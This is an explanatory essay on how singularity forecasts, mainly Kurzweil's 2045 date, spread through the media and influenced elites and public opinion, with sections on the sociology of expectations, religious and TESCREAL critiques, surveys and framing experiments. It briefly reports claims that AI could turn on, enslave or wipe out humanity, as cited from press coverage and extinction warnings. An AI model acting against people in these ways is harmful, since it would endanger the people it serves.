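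Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that the singularity would arrive in 2045, and he kept that date in the sequel of June 2024. That month The Guardian interviewed him under the headline "We are going to expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045", which Currier (2024) reposted on a blog about copyright. A year later, Popular Mechanics published Orf's *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (2025). Because the predicted date is fixed, editors can write a new headline each year by updating the number of years left, which was 19 in the 2026 headlines.

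Sputnik Türkiye's *Fütürist Kurzweil’den ‘insanlık tekilliğe 19 yıl içinde ulaşacak’ iddiası* (2026) appeared on 29 January. The Hungarian site Origo ran a version in February, and in November the Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije reprinted Orf's Popular Mechanics article in full as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026). The Turkish and Hungarian versions follow Orf's article almost paragraph by paragraph and repeat his mistakes.

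Orf wrote in 2025 that the idea of a singularity comes from quantum physics, and both sites repeated this. But Vinge took his comparison from black holes, which physicists describe with general relativity. Klainerman quotes Vinge's 1983 phrase, "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

All three 2026 articles claim that Kurzweil tied human-level AI to a machine that could do a trillion calculations per second, which he expected in 2029. In his 1999 book, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2009, and he estimated the brain's speed to be 20,000 times higher. Graphics cards passed a trillion calculations per second before 2010, so if the articles were right, human-level AI would be long overdue.

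Relative dates caused another error. In a 2024 TED talk, Kurzweil maintained that human-level AI was five years away, which meant 2029. Origo wrote in February 2026 that he still expects human-level AI within five years. That would mean 2031, yet the same article gives the date as 2029.

Orf wrote that other experts, including Bostrom and the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, think some kind of merger with machines is probably inevitable, but Sputnik Türkiye left out "probably". Orf ended by claiming that no evidence currently points the other way, and Origo ended by saying that nothing seems able to stop the change. But computing per dollar has fallen well behind Kurzweil's 2001 formula. Orf also repeated Kurzweil's forecast that medicine will offset ageing by the early 2030s, without mentioning that Kurzweil had already postponed it.

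Other outlets were less accurate. In Peru, La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) omitted the word "general" and reported that Kurzweil had predicted in 1999 that AI would emerge around 2029. In July, the Kazakh news site Caravan credited him with a forecast that neural networks will enslave humanity in 2046 and that humans will die out some 200 years later, whereas Kurzweil predicts a merger that benefits people. Caravan also claimed that his predictions are accurate to within a year, but Armstrong's volunteers judged only about a third of his ten-year predictions right. The trade site NAB Amplify wrote that he had "revised his timeline" for the singularity, although he had kept the same date.

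In a short article, the Romanian agency Mediafax correctly dates the claim to both books, warns that these are only predictions and mentions a sceptical review in The Washington Post. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* opens by saying that Kurzweil has "again" made a bold prophecy, but at least adds that the forecast is decades old.

Readers who meet the same claim on several sites may take the copies for independent confirmation. Repetition alone can make a claim seem more likely to be true. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. Ratings of repeated statements rose over the sessions, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. According to the publisher's page for Kurzweil's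 latest book, his earlier ones inspired "thousands of articles", and the 2026 reports suggest that many of those articles could be versions of one another.

### Reach and influence

Time's issue of 21 February 2011 clearly reached many people, though it is much harder to find out whether it changed what they believed or did. Its cover story was Lev Grossman's "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which the Time contents page for Asia also lists as the cover there. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* reported that every edition worldwide had the same cover, and called it the most mainstream endorsement of the singularity in popular media up to then. Grossman treated the idea as "a serious hypothesis", in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the singularity*.

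The blogger intuitivefred888 (2011) reports in *Time magazine and human immortality* that, at the end of the year, Time listed the story among its most e-mailed, most retweeted and most written-about. The blogger mentioned the story to a retired nuclear physicist, who answered "Bullshit". Readers who rejected the story could also have e-mailed it to friends, so the e-mail count doesn't show how many people believed it.

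The story also changed as it spread. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced the story to five "incredible predictions" and included the possibility that robots will turn on us. In 2024, Time's *Ray Kurzweil* traced the 2045 forecast to the magazine's own cover story, which appeared six years after the book that made the forecast.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached fewer people, but its influence is better documented. Fisher and Severini write that it hugely influenced elite opinion about the dangers of AI, and some prominent readers have said it influenced them. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Despite their concern, both men helped found OpenAI that December to build superhuman AI. The book may have strengthened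 their concern rather than created it, since Hassabis had already warned Musk about superhuman machines.

Tim Urban brought similar ideas to a general audience on his blog Wait But Why. In *The AI Revolution* (2015), he writes that the post took him three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading, and he calls AI "by far THE most important topic for our future". Urban is thus a documented case of the literature changing a reader's mind. Musk recommended the post and later that year invited Urban to write about his companies, which suggests that the post had influential readers, though Musk already agreed with much of it.

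*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario based partly on METR's time horizons, reached the White House within weeks of publication. US Vice President J. D. Vance told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the United States might pause AI development, Vance replied that China might not do the same. There is no sign that the scenario changed the administration's policy.

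In June 2025 Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on his personal blog. Klainerman quotes its opening claim, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Altman predicted that AI systems able to produce new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world perhaps in 2027. The essay's effect is almost impossible to isolate, because hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT and could form their own opinions about AI.

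The clearest link to a political response comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The statement, signed by leading researchers and company heads, warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to Fisher and Severini, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a set of measures less than two weeks later and presented them as a response to the warning. They object that he treated the statement as the uniform view of experts, who disagree deeply.

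In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused AI companies of risking human extinction. His posts on X drew more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman, though X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for many. Politicians began to talk about tighter control, and Amodei called for a slowdown the same week. It is unclear how much Coxon's posts contributed, because the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier and employees of several laboratories had already published their letter.

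### Promises that become obligations

Forecasts can also affect the future they describe. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist, explained how in his 1993 doctoral thesis. Engineers promise that a technology will do something valuable. If funders accept the promise, they put it on their agenda, and the engineers have to deliver it. Rivals join in because they fear falling behind, and their work makes the promise look more credible. By then, anyone who gives up risks losing money, staff and reputation.

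In their review of this field, "The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology" (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente argue that expectations attract investment and coordinate people who may never meet. Moore's law is a standard example. From the 1990s, chip makers planned years ahead with a shared industry roadmap, and equipment suppliers worked to the same dates. The trend that Kurzweil extrapolated was therefore partly a plan, which could continue for as long as companies believed in it and could afford it. That is a reason to trust the trend over a few years but not over forty.

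Much of the history of AI companies fits van Lente's account. Hassabis raised his first money by promising to solve intelligence, and DeepMind's progress helped provoke the founding of OpenAI. Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge's 1993 essay already included competition as a cause of the singularity, since people would stop at nothing to be first to build superhuman machines. They conclude that belief in transformative AI reinforces itself, because anyone who expects it soon has a reason to race to build it. Forecasters also often have a stake in their forecasts. Altman and Amodei run AI companies, and Kurzweil works for Google.

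Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 supports the claim that promises are hard to abandon. The company's own waiting period for new models is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The Straits Times attributed the difference to investors and competitors. But OpenAI paused some training that summer, so a serious enough incident can interrupt the cycle at least briefly.

A promise can also attract plenty of money and still fail. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logic. Western governments responded with their own programmes, as van Lente's account would lead us to expect, but logic programming did not produce human-like AI. The sociology explains why people invest in an idea but is little help in judging whether it will work.

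Borup and his co-authors also discuss the "certainty trough", a pattern proposed by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who produce technical knowledge tend to know its weaknesses, so they are less certain than people who are committed to a technology but are further from the research. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest the opposite for AI. Researchers at leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, although their financial interest may explain this as well as any inside knowledge.

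Expectations can drive talent away as well as attract it. Klainerman reports that many young mathematicians wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense, but gives no figures for how many have left. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a new Fields Medalist, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls such confident forecasts irresponsible. If enough students leave, mathematics will depend more on machines even if Tsimerman is wrong.

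### Rapture and ideology

Kurzweil's critics often compare the singularity to the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. Ken MacLeod's science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) has a character joke about a Rapture for nerds, and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross called their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Reviewers of Kurzweil's 2024 book made the same comparison. The New Republic's *The Prophet* makes it in the title, and The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* remarks that Kurzweil always capitalizes the Singularity, "like the Rapture".

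The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci developed this comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that Moravec's and Kurzweil's books share the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, the present world is flawed and the body is a limitation, but a transformed world is coming in which people will have new and better bodies, with uploading taking the place of resurrection in Moravec's and Kurzweil's version. Geraci also argued that popular books of this kind help AI and robotics win prestige and public money, which connects his reading to van Lente's.

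The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil well. He has called the singularity humanity's destiny, and Fisher and Severini note that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The comparison fits Good and Solomonoff much less well, because their arguments concern machines that design machines and include no promise of eternal life. One version of the religious reading can be tested. If forecasters were mainly hoping to be saved, they should tend to predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala looked for that pattern and did not find it.

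In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize seven overlapping movements on political grounds. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, which shared the aim of improving the human species. They think these movements persuaded wealthy people to fund the race for general AI, to the detriment of people whom current AI already harms. Documented links between the Extropians' email list, Yudkowsky's institute, Thiel and DeepMind support part of this history.

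Defenders answer that the movements disagree about the most important question. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on superhuman AI, whereas Andreessen equates slowing AI with killing people. They add that a claim's origin does not determine whether it is true. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, and a person who longs for immortality can still measure computing prices correctly. Hinton, who fears that AI could cause extinction, has said that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in temperament and that he is "mildly depressed", but his mood does not affect what AI will do.

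This reply works best where other people can check the evidence. METR's test results would mean the same whoever had published them. But when a forecast rests on somebody's judgement, readers have to decide how far to trust that person, so the person's money, hopes and social circle matter. Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can't show that a machine meant to do everything is safe, because they normally test a system against a defined purpose.

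### What the public expects

Few surveys mention the singularity by name, but several cover AI that surpasses people. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked Americans how likely it was that machines would be better than a typical person at almost all economically important tasks by 2028. The median answer, years before ChatGPT, was 54%. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance by about 2061, though for a stricter definition.

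The table adds surveys by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, the Pew Research Center, and the Future of Life Institute.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | 2,000 Americans | Chance of machines better at almost all tasks by 2028 | Median 54% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | About 1,100 Americans | When will AI be sentient? | Median 5 years |
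| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 Americans | AI's effect on the country over 20 years | 17% positive, 35% negative |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 Americans | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 50% concerned, 10% excited |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 Americans | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until proven safe, or never |

Pew also put its 2024 question to about 1,000 AI experts, and 56% expected a positive effect, more than three times the public's share. The experts may differ from the public because they know AI better or because they chose to work on it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superhuman AI, so its results warrant more caution than Pew's. However, the Sentience Institute also found that 63% of respondents favoured banning AI smarter than people.

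Americans are more concerned about AI than people in a typical country. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States. All these surveys predate the Hugging Face attack and the warnings that followed, so opinion may have changed since.

None of the results establishes that popular writing about the singularity shaped what people expect, because that would take an experiment. Respondents may have picked up their views from films, using chatbots or worrying about their jobs.

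### Experiments on stories and warnings

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. But the average estimate was 0.47% for an invasion followed by a break in relations, and 0.14% for a break in relations.

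A reader of *AI 2027* may make the same mistake of treating a story's coherence as strong evidence that it will come true, because the scenario gives a plausible reason for each event.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a different effect in "Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025). Gebru and other critics had argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as biased software. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines that warned of catastrophe, described AI's present harms or stressed its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks.

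Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, so this kind of writing can change minds at least briefly. The headlines did not make participants less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another.

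However, participants saw only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the extra worry lasts or what years of such coverage do. The experiments also measured concern, and people can worry about one thing without worrying less about another. Legislators and research funders have limited time and money, so extinction warnings could still displace other subjects from their agendas. Researchers could test this by comparing what parliaments debated and what funders paid for before and after warnings such as the 2023 statement.
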